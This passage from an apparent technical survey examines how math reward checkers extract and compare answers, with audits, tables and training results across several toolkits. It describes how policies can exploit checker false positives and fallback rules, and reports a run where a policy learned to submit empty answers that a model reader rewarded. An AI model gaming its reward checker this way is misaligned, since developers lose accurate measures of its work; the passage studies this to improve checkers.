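| Deterministic context-free | A stack, and never a choice between two moves | Correctly nested brackets | Yes |
| Context-free in general | A stack, and sometimes a choice between moves | Strings that read the same in both directions | No |

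A stack is memory that a program reads last item first, the order it needs to match each closing bracket with the most recent open one.

For regular formats, a short procedure can find any disagreement between two parsers. Each parser has a fixed number of internal states, and each character moves it from one state to another. A program gives both parsers the same characters and tracks the pair of states they are in. If one parser has 5 states and the other 8, there are only 40 possible pairs. The program visits every pair that some string can lead to. If it reaches a pair in which one parser accepts and the other rejects, the parsers disagree on the string that led there. If it finds no such pair, they accept the same strings. Running this on the XTuner pattern and the small grammar for answer lines would quickly find "#### ,", which the pattern accepts and the grammar rejects.

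A parser for nested brackets also has to remember which brackets are still open. Any number can be open at once, so there are infinitely many pairs of parser states to compare. Mathematicians still found a procedure for deciding whether two parsers accept the same inputs when the formats are deterministic, but only in 1997, according to Ali and Smith.

No general procedure can decide whether two context-free grammars accept the same strings. A program can test every string, in order of length, against both grammars. If the grammars differ, the program will eventually find a string that only one of them accepts, but if they agree, it will run forever without confirming that. This is another reason for Sassaman and colleagues' advice to keep message formats simple.

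The result rules out a single method for every pair of grammars, but someone may still prove that two particular parsers agree, and two copies of the same parser obviously do. The 2011 report gives the example of Dejector, a program that checks database queries before they reach the database. Other programs of this type used a similar grammar from somewhere else, and the small differences left gaps in their checks. Dejector uses the database's own grammar, so it works with only one version of the database.

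Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith point out in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that most practical formats are technically finite, because their length fields have a maximum size. In theory, a program could compare two parsers for such a format by trying every input, but there would be more inputs than atoms in the universe. Undecidability is probably best understood as a warning that comparison will be hard, since real parsers rarely meet the theorem's exact conditions.

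### Same strings, different meanings

Two programs may read the same input differently even if their grammars have been proven to accept the same strings. For example, two calculators can both accept every subtraction, but for "8-3-2" one that works from the left gets 3 and one that works from the right gets 7. Comparing only the strings they accept would not reveal this difference.

Ali and Smith distinguish weak equivalence, where two grammars accept the same strings, from structural equivalence, where they also build matching parse trees. For context-free grammars in general, weak equivalence is undecidable but structural equivalence is decidable. If each rule puts brackets around what it produces, the tree can be read from the string, which makes the comparison easier. Structural equivalence can be too strict a test, however, since two grammars may build differently shaped trees and still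 lead to the same result. It also requires both parsers to exist as grammars, and Ali and Smith found that real programs often mix parsing with other code. In one case, the "parser" was a command-line tool searching for a keyword.

Two programs can build the same parse tree from a message and still interpret it differently. A web request begins with a method, which specifies the type of action, and some server software lets a later line override it. GitLab, a platform for software projects, had a vulnerability in which the program in front ignored the override and the program behind it applied it. Both could have divided the request into identical parts. Sassaman and colleagues leave out cases like this, where programs decode a message identically but act on it differently.

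This gap affects even the formats that Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues prefer. Their shorter article from the same year, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, names JSON as close to their ideal for exchanging nested data, because parsing it needs nothing stronger than a context-free grammar. Yet when a JSON object repeats a name, parsers disagree about which value to use, because the grammar allows the repetition without specifying a choice.

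*dippy_gram* (Kallus and Smith, 2023) presents a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs, for comparing parsers of web addresses. Earlier tools of this type checked only whether each parser reported success or failure. This fuzzer also compares the parsers' output, and it found many bugs in popular Python ones.

### The readers of a model's response

A policy's response has at least four readers. The checker reads it to decide the reward. The checker's designer has an idea of how the checker should read the response, even if they never see it. When developers test the finished model, a grader, often a different program from the checker, reads its responses. Later, users read its responses and may know nothing about a required format.

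Two of these readers are people, and Ali and Smith count people among the parties to a parser differential. In one of their examples, a malicious file had a name that began "has been verified". The PDF reader treated these words as part of a file name and displayed the name inside its warning, so to a person the warning looked like a statement that the file was safe.

In the printer problem, they can easily disagree about the reply "It prints 1200 pages, or perhaps 1250".

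| Reader | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checker that takes the last number | 1250 | Reward of 1 |
| Designer | A guess between two numbers | Wrong |
| Grader that takes the first number | 1200 | Wrong |
| User | Two possible answers | Has to work it out again |

The disagreement between the checker and the designer is a false positive. Developers may notice the one between the checker and the grader, because the reward rises during training while the test score doesn't. If they use the same extraction code for both programs, the two will agree even when neither reads responses as the designer intended, and a policy that learns to exploit a fallback rule will raise both the reward and the test score.

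The comparison with security is closest in how the differentials are found. An attacker tries many inputs and keeps the ones that work. A training run also samples many responses, and the update makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the checker misreads one in every 10,000 of a policy's responses in the policy's favour. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with about 5.3 million responses, that would happen some 530 times even if the rate never rose, and each reward tends to raise it. This can happen without the policy intending it or knowing that the checker exists.

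The comparison is also looser because there is no deliberate search. An attacker can study two parsers and construct an input that no ordinary sender would write, such as a name with a null character in the middle. Reward can only reinforce what a policy already writes from time to time. The designer of a checker can therefore start with the inputs the policy is likely to produce, while security engineers have to consider every possible input. This advantage may shrink as training changes what the policy writes.

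The consequences also differ, because one forged login can be a disaster but a single undeserved reward barely changes a policy. The harm from a reward checker's mistake depends on how often the checker makes it and whether the policy can learn to cause it.

The formal results apply only in part, because they concern two parsers and the designer's reading is usually not written down. If the designer writes a grammar for what the checker should accept, a program can search for strings on which the grammar and the checker disagree. Without a grammar, the designer has to read sample responses and judge them one at a time.

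## Finding the answer in a response

A response to a competition problem can run to thousands of words and contain dozens of numbers, and the extraction step must select one answer. The programmer decides in advance how much of the text to search, what pattern to look for, which match to keep if there are several, and what to do if there are none. Each decision usually takes a line or two of code, and a difference in one line can give two checkers different results for the same response.

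### How much of the text to search

XTuner's GSM8K checker searches only the last 300 characters of a response because, according to a comment in the code, regular expressions can be slow on very long strings and the answer is usually near the end. The comment also describes 300 characters as "a safe approximation for 300 tokens", which seems wrong, since English text averages roughly four characters per token and the window therefore holds about 75 tokens, or some fifty words. If a policy gives the right answer after the hash marks and then adds a long paragraph checking its work, the hash marks fall outside the window and the response earns 0. Oumi, another open-source training toolkit, has almost the same function without the limit, so it would reward that response.

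NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), a math checker for reinforcement learning, also keeps 300 characters, with a better reason. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has 159 characters. But the code also has a stricter mode that accepts only a boxed answer identical to the reference answer. This mode searches only the last 100 characters, including eight for the box itself, so a policy can't earn the reward for the 159-character answer.

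Some responses contain no final answer because they reach the length cap, the maximum number of tokens the model may write. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. It scored 93.18% with a cap of 1,024 tokens and 51.55% with a cap of 256, where 59.2% of the responses stopped at the cap. A strict rule usually returns nothing for an unfinished response, but a rule that takes the last number returns whatever number came before the cutoff. *Tulu 3* handles unfinished responses separately from extraction, giving each a penalty of 10, the same size as the reward for a correct answer.

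### Which match to keep

Developers have copied the GSM8K function into many toolkits, with small changes. The strict modes in XTuner, Oumi and siiRL's *Reward Interface* all search for the same pattern, but XTuner and Oumi keep the last match, while siiRL keeps the first. If a policy writes "#### 1,200", notices a mistake, and writes "#### 1,250", XTuner and Oumi extract 1250 and siiRL extracts 1200. Training against siiRL's version would discourage a policy from correcting an answer it has already marked.

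The two versions may come from the same code. Oumi's file credits verl, a widely used reinforcement-learning library. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined a copy of verl's function in another project's training code and found that it takes the first match.

The choice matters most when a response mentions several candidates. Take this one:

`\boxed{12} fails the second condition, so \boxed{18}. This took 2 steps.`

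A person would read 18 as the final answer, so the response is correct only if the reference answer is 18. The table shows what four common rules extract and how each would grade the response against three possible reference answers.

| Rule | Extracts | Reference answer 18 | Reference answer 12 | Reference answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 12 | False negative | False positive | Correct refusal |
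| Last box | 18 | Correct reward | Correct refusal | Correct refusal |
| Last number | 2 | False negative | Correct refusal | False positive |
| Text after "Answer:" | Nothing | False negative | Correct refusal | Correct refusal |

Three of the four rules reject the right answer, but a false positive requires a coincidence, because the misread number has to equal the reference answer. This is probably why extraction produces more false negatives than false positives when no model is being trained against it. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), a study of how language models learn mathematics, gives the example of a problem whose answer is 2 and a response that says "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". The rule extracted 2 and marked the response correct. The researchers found only a handful of such cases across all the models they tested.

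Taking the last box does well in the table, but it isn't always right either. *(Math) Evalution*, HKUST NLP's documentation for an answer-checking program, includes a worked solution to a problem in which a boxed number stands for how many divisors that number has. The last box contains 12, but the answer is 6. The program extracts 6 because it finds the sentence "Therefore, $6$ is our answer".

### Braces inside braces

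The simple pattern that cuts a boxed fraction short can be written like this:

`\\boxed\{(.*?)\}`

The question mark makes the pattern match as few characters as possible, so on `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` it stops at the numerator's closing brace and returns `\frac{1`.

Removing the question mark makes the pattern match as many characters as possible. It then extracts the whole fraction, but from the response with two boxes it extracts `12} fails the second condition, so \boxed{18`, because the match runs from the first box to the last closing brace in the line.

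The usual remedy is a short loop that adds one to a count at every opening brace, subtracts one at every closing brace, and stops when the count returns to zero. For `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` the count goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the loop returns the whole fraction. Both NVIDIA's code and *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, extract boxed answers this way.

NVIDIA's loop counts `\{`, which LaTeX prints as a visible brace, the same way it counts an ordinary `{`. If an answer contains an unpaired `\{`, as a definition by cases sometimes does, the count never reaches zero and the code finds no answer.

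A box can also stay open because the policy omitted the last brace. NVIDIA's code then returns nothing. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* falls back to a simpler pattern that stops at the first closing brace. For `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}` it returns `\frac{1`, so the fallback repeats the mistake that the counting loop prevents.

### What fallback rules add

A fallback rule should accept more than the strict rule it backs up, but the GSM8K function's flexible mode doesn't always do so, partly because it doesn't delete commas. With a reference answer of 1250, XTuner's two modes treat four endings as follows.

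| End of the response | Strict mode | Flexible mode |
|---|---|---|
| "#### 1250" | 1250, reward | 1250, reward |
| "#### 1,250" | 1250, reward | "1,250", no reward |
| "so it prints 1250 pages" | Nothing, no reward | 1250, reward |
| "The answer is 1250." | Nothing, no reward | "1250.", no reward |

The flexible mode fails on the last ending because, like the strict mode, it keeps the final full stop. The code skips a match that is only a full stop, but not one that ends with a full stop. Switching from strict to flexible mode to avoid false negatives therefore introduces some new ones.

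ModelScope's code has a longer chain of rules. It tries the last box, then the text after the first "the answer is", and finally the last number. It applies the box rule whenever the word "boxed" appears anywhere in the response, and reads what follows the last occurrence. If a policy writes `\boxed{18}` and then adds "I have boxed the answer", the code extracts "the answer" and never tries another rule.

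The same code runs the reference answer through the chain. If a dataset stores that answer as a bare `\frac{1}{2}`, the code finds no box and no phrase, so it takes the last number, which is 2. It would then reject a response of one half and reward a response of 2. Storing reference answers in boxes avoids the problem, but the function doesn't require it. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has a milder version of this inconsistency. It sets a priority for the box when it reads the reference answer but uses the default priority when it reads the response.

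The order of the rules also affects which answer is extracted. For numerical problems, *SLMJury* tries, in order, the hash marks, the last box, phrases such as "final answer is", any whole number with commas in it, and the last number. If a response has no marker and ends "The total is 12,000, so each person pays 400", the program extracts 12,000 instead of 400 because the comma rule comes before the last-number rule.

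Math-Verify, a library for checking math answers from the AI company Hugging Face, has a more general system. According to the description on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the library tries its patterns in order from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the later matches first. It returns the first match that it can convert into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

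Under these rules, the library can grade an earlier answer when the final one is malformed. Suppose the policy rejects `\boxed{12}` and then makes a typo in its last box that SymPy can't interpret. The library then grades 12 instead. Sassaman and colleagues' criticism of Postel applies here, since the answer that counts depends on what SymPy can convert, and nobody has written that down as a grammar.

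Developers can apply a fallback rule when extraction finds nothing, and also when the comparison fails. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, a large language model re-extracted the answer from every response that the first rule had marked wrong. The researchers note that this step can only raise a score. It corrects false negatives and may add false positives, but it can't remove existing ones because it never checks responses that have already passed.

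Lyu collected nine extractors from six public repositories and found that they do five different things when every rule fails. Some return nothing, some the word "[invalid]", and some an empty string. Others can return a run of punctuation, and one returns the entire response. Lyu scored multiple-choice answers by their first character, so with this last extractor, a response without a box that began with "Answer" counted as a choice of option A. The extractor marked 6.99% of the untrained models' multiple-choice responses correct this way. Lyu was using it outside its normal setting, however, since its own training code applies it only to text in a box.

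CAMEL-AI's code reports an error rather than a wrong answer when it can't parse the response or the reference answer, so a developer can count how often parsing fails. If a checker gives a reward of 0 for both parsing failures and wrong answers, the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

### One set of responses, several scores

Researchers can isolate the effect of answer extraction by saving a model's responses once and scoring them with different rules. Verma did this with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The model scored 90.37% under a rule that takes the last number and 87.87% under a rule that requires hash marks. It scored 54.59% under a rule that looks for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", because that rule often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The loosest of several plausible rules can therefore be the least accurate.

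*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, made a similar comparison on MATH-500 and found larger differences. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer each of the 500 problems eight times. They asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had already been trained to put final answers in a box, and it often did only that. They scored the same 4,000 responses in three ways, and later repeated the comparison on a version of the model they had trained further.

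| Scorer | Extraction | Comparison | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text after "Answer:", in the last 300 characters | Identical strings after normalisation | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| B | As A, then the box if A finds nothing | As A | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| C | Math-Verify's own rules | Mathematical equivalence | 96.35% | 93.00% |

For the original model, A and C differ by 77.80 points. A and B differ only in the box rule, so the 59.60 points between them are due to extraction. The post attributes the other 18.20 to comparison, because A and B treat answers such as 0.5 and one half as different.

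That second attribution is less certain because C also extracts answers differently, applying its own patterns to the full response. Some of the 18.20 points may therefore come from extraction. Running B's extracted answers through C's equivalence test would separate the two effects, but the post doesn't report doing this.

The 10 points that *Tulu 3* sometimes gained from looser extraction in 2024 look modest next to these gaps. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows that the effect varies widely between models. The company had required answers in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." When it rescored 3,751 models with Math-Verify, their average on difficult math problems rose by only 4.66 points, but the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because they usually box their answers, which the old rule couldn't extract. Math-Verify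 also compared answers differently, so these figures reflect changes in both extraction and comparison.

A score gap between two answer formats can come from the model as well as from the extraction rule. Sang, Xu and colleagues, in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, tested Qwen3 models without their long reasoning mode. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 80.5% when the prompt asked for a box and the scorer looked for one, and 60.4% when both used "Answer:". Across three test sets, 9.5% of responses had a correct answer in a box that the "Answer:" rule had missed. Counting these raised the score from 55.2% to 64.8%, still well below the result with boxes. Some of the remaining difference may come from the stricter comparison rule in the "Answer:" condition, but the unfamiliar instruction also seems to have made the model worse at the problems, which better extraction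 would not fix.

### When training moves the answer

The last column of the scorer table shows results from the same three programs after training had changed the model's style. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly by having it imitate its own responses to a prompt that asked for concision, and they gave no reward for correct answers. Scorer A measured an improvement of 66.42 points, while scorer C measured a drop of 3.35.

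The post attributes A's increase partly to simpler notation, such as 1/2 in place of a LaTeX fraction, which A's normalisation rules could handle. The position of the answer seems to have mattered more. The box rule added 59.60 points before training and 0.73 afterwards, so by then nearly all the answers that B could match must have followed "Answer:".

C's decrease also comes largely from extraction. After training, many responses had an "Answer:" line and no box. Outside boxes and other LaTeX, Math-Verify's patterns accept only numbers and arithmetic expressions, so they miss answers such as "north" or "B". The researchers added a pass that puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and runs Math-Verify again. This recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses and raised the score back to about 96.2%. For the original model, the extra pass added at most 0.73 points. The training therefore left accuracy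 almost unchanged, despite a large gain on one scorer and a loss on another.

The extra pass counts a response as correct if either reading matches. A response with 12 in a box and 18 after "Answer:" would then be marked correct whether the reference answer was 12 or 18. This probably matters little in a test, but in training it would reward a policy for giving two different answers.

Lyu found that extraction can distort gains from reinforcement learning in the same way. On 500 school science questions, Lyu compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. Measured accuracy was 30.6 points higher after training with either of two extractors that read only boxes. It was 1.0 point higher with an extractor that also reads letters in the text, and 1.8 points lower with one that looks for an "Answer:" line. The original model had usually stated its choice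 in a sentence, while the trained model put it in a box.

Lyu wrote an extractor that reads a stated answer in either place, and used it on four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. With this extractor, the change in layout accounted for 82% of the gain measured by the public extractors on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The figure was 77% when language models independently read a sample of the responses. The share depends on the model, and was only about 2% for one pair with 32 billion parameters, because the original model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to.

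In the training domain too, a gain under a strict scorer can reflect both better answers and better formatting. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) separates the two by leaving the score of every boxed answer unchanged and applying fallback rules only to responses that have no box and finished within the length cap. These rules take the last explicit statement of an answer, or else the last sentence that draws a conclusion, or else the last line. The untrained model left 668 of the 4,499 problems without a boxed answer. Those problems added 2.75 points to the overall gain under strict scoring and 1.49 with the fallback rules. On the rest, accuracy fell, which subtracted 0.24 points under both methods. The total gain was therefore 2.51 points under strict scoring and 1.25 with the fallback rules.

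## Deciding whether the answer matches

After extracting an answer, the checker has to decide whether it means the same thing as the reference answer. Programmers usually compare the two as strings, numbers or algebraic expressions, and each method misjudges some pairs.

### Strings, numbers and expressions

The simplest method normalises both strings and tests whether they are identical. The normalising code deletes or rewrites whatever its programmer considered harmless, such as spaces, dollar signs and alternative LaTeX commands for the same fraction. It does no arithmetic, so if the reference answer is `10^3` and the policy writes 1000, the strings still differ and a correct answer gets no reward. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this pair among its examples of correct answers that rule-based checkers can miss.

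Deleting characters can also change what an answer means. The GSM8K function removes commas so that "1,250" matches "1250". If a policy writes "3,14" with a decimal comma, the function turns it into 314. If the reference answer is 12 and the policy writes "#### 1,2" to give two solutions, 1 and 2, the function turns this into 12 and rewards it.

Numeric comparison converts both answers to numbers and accepts the response if they are close enough. It needs some allowance because policies round their answers. With a relative tolerance $\tau$, a response $a$ passes against a reference answer $r$ when

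$$|a - r| \le \tau\,|r|$$

A common setting is $\tau = 10^{-4}$, or 0.01% of the reference answer.

| Reference answer | Response | Difference | Largest difference allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 9,998 | 1 | 0.9999 | Rejected |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 100 | Accepted |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | 0.0043 | 0.0086 | Accepted |
| 6.46 | 84/13 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 | Rejected |

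An answer that is off by one passes once the reference answer reaches $1/\tau$, which is 10,000 here. For a reference answer of one million, 201 whole numbers earn the reward. Being off by one is a typical mistake in counting problems, where only the exact number is right. A policy can't choose the size of the reference answer, so it can't seek out this error as it could a weak fallback rule. But on problems with large answers, the reward doesn't distinguish an exact answer from a near miss.

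The last two rows show the opposite problem. Each pairs a fraction with its value rounded to two decimal places, yet one passes and the other fails, because a relative tolerance does not depend on how many decimals the writer kept. An absolute tolerance, which allows the same difference for every answer, can be too loose for small numbers. A tolerance of 0.0001 accepts 0.00015 for 0.0001, an error of 50%.

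Symbolic comparison turns both answers into algebraic expressions, usually with SymPy, and tests whether they are equal, for example by simplifying their difference. It can match $\frac{1-p^2}{3}$ with $\frac{-p^2+1}{3}$, which a string rule would miss, but it tends to fail on notation and context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct responses that a rule-based checker rejected. In the first, the question asks for an angle, the reference answer is $\pi/4$, and the response is 45°. In the second, the reference answer is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the response writes out the same quantity as $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$.

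Some checkers try the three methods in turn and accept the response as soon as one succeeds. This accepts many right answers that a single method would miss, but it also accepts any wrong answer that one of the methods accepts. For example, if the correct answer is 10,000 and the response gives 10,001, the string comparison rejects it, the numeric comparison accepts it, and the symbolic comparison, which would have rejected it, never runs.

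### An audit of four checkers

Measuring a checker's errors requires correct verdicts, which usually come from asking people or a stronger model to judge thousands of answers. Xin avoided this by constructing answers with known verdicts. The audit applies 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers. Some rewrites can't change the meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction larger. If a checker rejects the result, that is a false negative. Other rewrites always change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, so accepting the result is a false positive.

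For some rewrites, such as putting the answer in a box or adding a unit, Xin reports the results without counting them as errors, because not every checker is meant to handle them. The differences are large. Math-Verify's default setting accepted every answer in scientific notation, while its plain-expression setting accepted none.

The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers across all the rewrites. The table covers the rewrites that preserve meaning and fall within each checker's scope.

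| Checker | Pairs in scope | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

An ideal checker would accept 100%. The second column shows that the checkers were scored on different inputs, although Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs. Sets and unreduced fractions such as 12/36 are outside the string normaliser's stated scope, so its score leaves out 2,696 pairs, all of which it rejected. Counting them would lower its acceptance rate to about 87%, almost the same as the cascade's.

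The two settings from the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of all 31,266 pairs. This figure needs some care because 8,313 of the pairs are outside the scope of the plain-expression setting. Even if the settings disagreed on every one of those, they still disagreed on nearly a third of the rest. A paper that reports using Math-Verify without naming the setting therefore omits a detail that can change its results a great deal.

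Before Xin's audit, the best-known figure came from Hugging Face, which reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers and blamed LaTeX parsing. Xin instead traced most failures to whitespace and punctuation, which accounted for 93.0% of failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed.

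The 93.0% partly reflects the choice of tests, since half of the pairs involved whitespace or punctuation. But the default setting rejected 37.2% of those pairs and only about 3% of the others, so the finding holds for Math-Verify. It holds less well for the other checkers. About a third of the string normaliser's failures came from pairing a fraction with a decimal, and about half of the cascade's came from unreduced fractions.

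The cascade accepted every right answer except those it failed to parse. Xin counts parsing failures separately from rejections, because otherwise a checker that crashes on a wrong answer would get credit for rejecting it. Separate counts also let a programmer see whether to fix the parser or the comparison.

The cascade uses a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, so it should accept an off-by-one answer when the reference answer is at least 10,000. In the audit, it returned a verdict on 1,287 off-by-one answers. It accepted all 206 with a reference answer of at least 10,000 and none of the 1,081 with a smaller one, so its average false-positive rate of 16.0% describes neither group. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

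Xin, an independent author, did the audit alone, and 2,000 of its 4,990 reference answers are synthetic. Xin added them because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the existing datasets. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, a gap of 31 points instead of 41, and the string normaliser and the cascade swap first and second place, although the paper says that the order stays the same. The audit also included no training runs, and real policies don't produce all the rewrites equally often. For example, a checker that fails on full stops does no harm if the policy never ends a boxed answer with one.

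### Right answers in real responses

Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers written by models. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math datasets and collected two responses to each problem, 8,000 in all, from four models of different strength. GPT-4o judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Two people judged 1,000 examples, some from a general science dataset, and GPT-4o's labels had an F1 score of 0.98 against theirs, where 1 means perfect agreement.

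They report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Recall is 100% minus the false-negative rate. Precision was at least 98% for every rule-based checker on every dataset. The table shows recall on responses from the strongest of the four models, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

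| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's math checker (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math's checker | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Math-Verify does better on mathematics here than in the audit, as one would expect if policies seldom write the punctuation it mishandles. It does much worse on general science, where answers are more varied, and rejected more than half of the correct ones.

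Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the right answers from the two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a lower share than for the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems with complicated answers, which only the stronger models solve. An unchanged checker may therefore reject a larger share of right answers as the policy improves.

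Xu and colleagues looked for false negatives in Big-Math, a dataset of over 250,000 problems. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem four times, and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two larger language models then judged these answers, and both marked 87,000 (38.5%) as right. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

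The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were right, which is not the false-negative rate. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 false negatives are less than 9% of all responses.

The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers, such as "odd" against a reference answer of "Any odd number of participants". Formatting came second, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality, came third. In the audit, by contrast, whitespace and punctuation dominate for Math-Verify. Xu and colleagues used a different checker and studied answers that a model had written. An audit like Xin's could not easily include paraphrases, because it needs rewrites that are guaranteed to preserve meaning.

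Their catalogue also counts 1.3% as matching 1.27%, and 85.71 as matching 600/7. A designer who wants exact answers would call these matches false positives, so any measured false-negative rate depends partly on how much rounding the designer allows.

### Asking a language model

Instead of writing equivalence rules, a programmer can ask a language model whether two answers match. The model can match "odd" with a whole sentence, or convert degrees to radians, even if nobody foresaw the case. This makes it the most lenient kind of checker, and nobody can write down in advance which answers it accepts. In the prompt Huang and colleagues used, the model has to put 1 or 0 in a box, so a program still has to extract its verdict.

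In a measurement on 500 competition problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model reader was wrong on 249, with 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. The rule-based checker was wrong on 52.

Gupta and Joshi's percentages are shares of all 500 problems, so they understate the model's false-positive and false-negative rates. The model produced 81 false negatives, so at least 81 answers were right and at most 419 were wrong. Its 168 false positives were 33.6% of all problems, but at least 40% of the wrong answers (168 of 419). Those 168 false positives also mean that at most 332 answers were right, so the false-negative rate was at least 24% (81 of 332).

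xVerify, a family of small models trained to judge answers, does much better. It returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning. On the same responses as in the recall table, Huang and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter version had a precision of at least 98.9% on all four math datasets. Its recall was 93.2% on DeepScaleR, slightly below Math-Verify's 93.5%, and 92.5% on Skywork-OR1, well above Math-Verify's 87.7%.

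The rule and the model work best together. Many developers run the rule first and use the model only to check the responses that the rule rejects. This raised recall to 97.7% on DeepScaleR and 95.8% on Skywork-OR1, while precision hardly changed, so the rule and the model evidently miss different answers. Running the rule first also helps with small reasoning models, which can reject obvious matches after reasoning about them. One with 1.5 billion parameters had a recall of 77.4% on DeepScaleR by itself and 96.8% when it ran after Math-Verify. Since GPT-4o supplied the labels, differences of a point or so in these figures may reflect its mistakes.

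Xu and colleagues' TinyV also checks only the responses that a rule has rejected. It is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples, half of them correct answers. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, it outputs "True" or "False". Because it outputs one word and runs only on rejected responses, it added about 6% to the computation needed for training. A variant that reasons before answering gave similar results, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

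A model reader that checks only the responses a rule rejected is much more useful when the rule rejects many right answers. On DeepScaleR, only about 7% of the responses that Math-Verify rejected were right, judging by how Huang and colleagues' random guesser performed. If the reader approves just 5% of the wrong ones, then for every 100 responses it checks, it adds about 5 false positives and recovers at most 7 right answers. In Big-Math, 38.5% of the responses that Prime Verifier rejected were right, so the same reader would add about 3 false positives and could recover 38 right answers.

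### Training against each kind of reader

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B several times, changing only the checker. The math columns show the average score on six tests after training on DeepScaleR or Skywork-OR1. The science column shows the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after training on general science problems. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so any run that later got worse looks better than its final checkpoint was.

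| Checker during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Math-Verify, then a general reasoning model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier, a fine-tuned reader | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Math-Verify, then the researchers' own fine-tuned reader | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Four of the results with model readers were about 2 to 4 points better than those with the rule alone. The largest gain was in general science, where the rule had rejected the most correct answers. On DeepScaleR, using the general reasoning model added 25.7% to the training time, and training longer with the rule alone didn't close the gap.

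The last row matters to anyone choosing a reader by its accuracy, because fine-tuning made this reader more accurate but worse as a training signal. The researchers fine-tuned the reasoning model from the third row to judge answers, and on the responses that Math-Verify rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of training on DeepScaleR, the policy's reward jumped while GPT-4o's judgement of the same responses didn't, and the policy's test scores later collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers with no content, which the reader marked as correct. The accuracy figures couldn't have predicted this, because they came from responses by models that had never trained against the reader. On general science, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

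*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* is less favourable to model readers in general. The paper trains four policies on DeepScaleR with the rule alone, with a language model alone, and with the rule followed by TinyV. The scores are averages over six math tests.

| Policy | Before training | Rule | Language model | Rule, then TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
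| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 |

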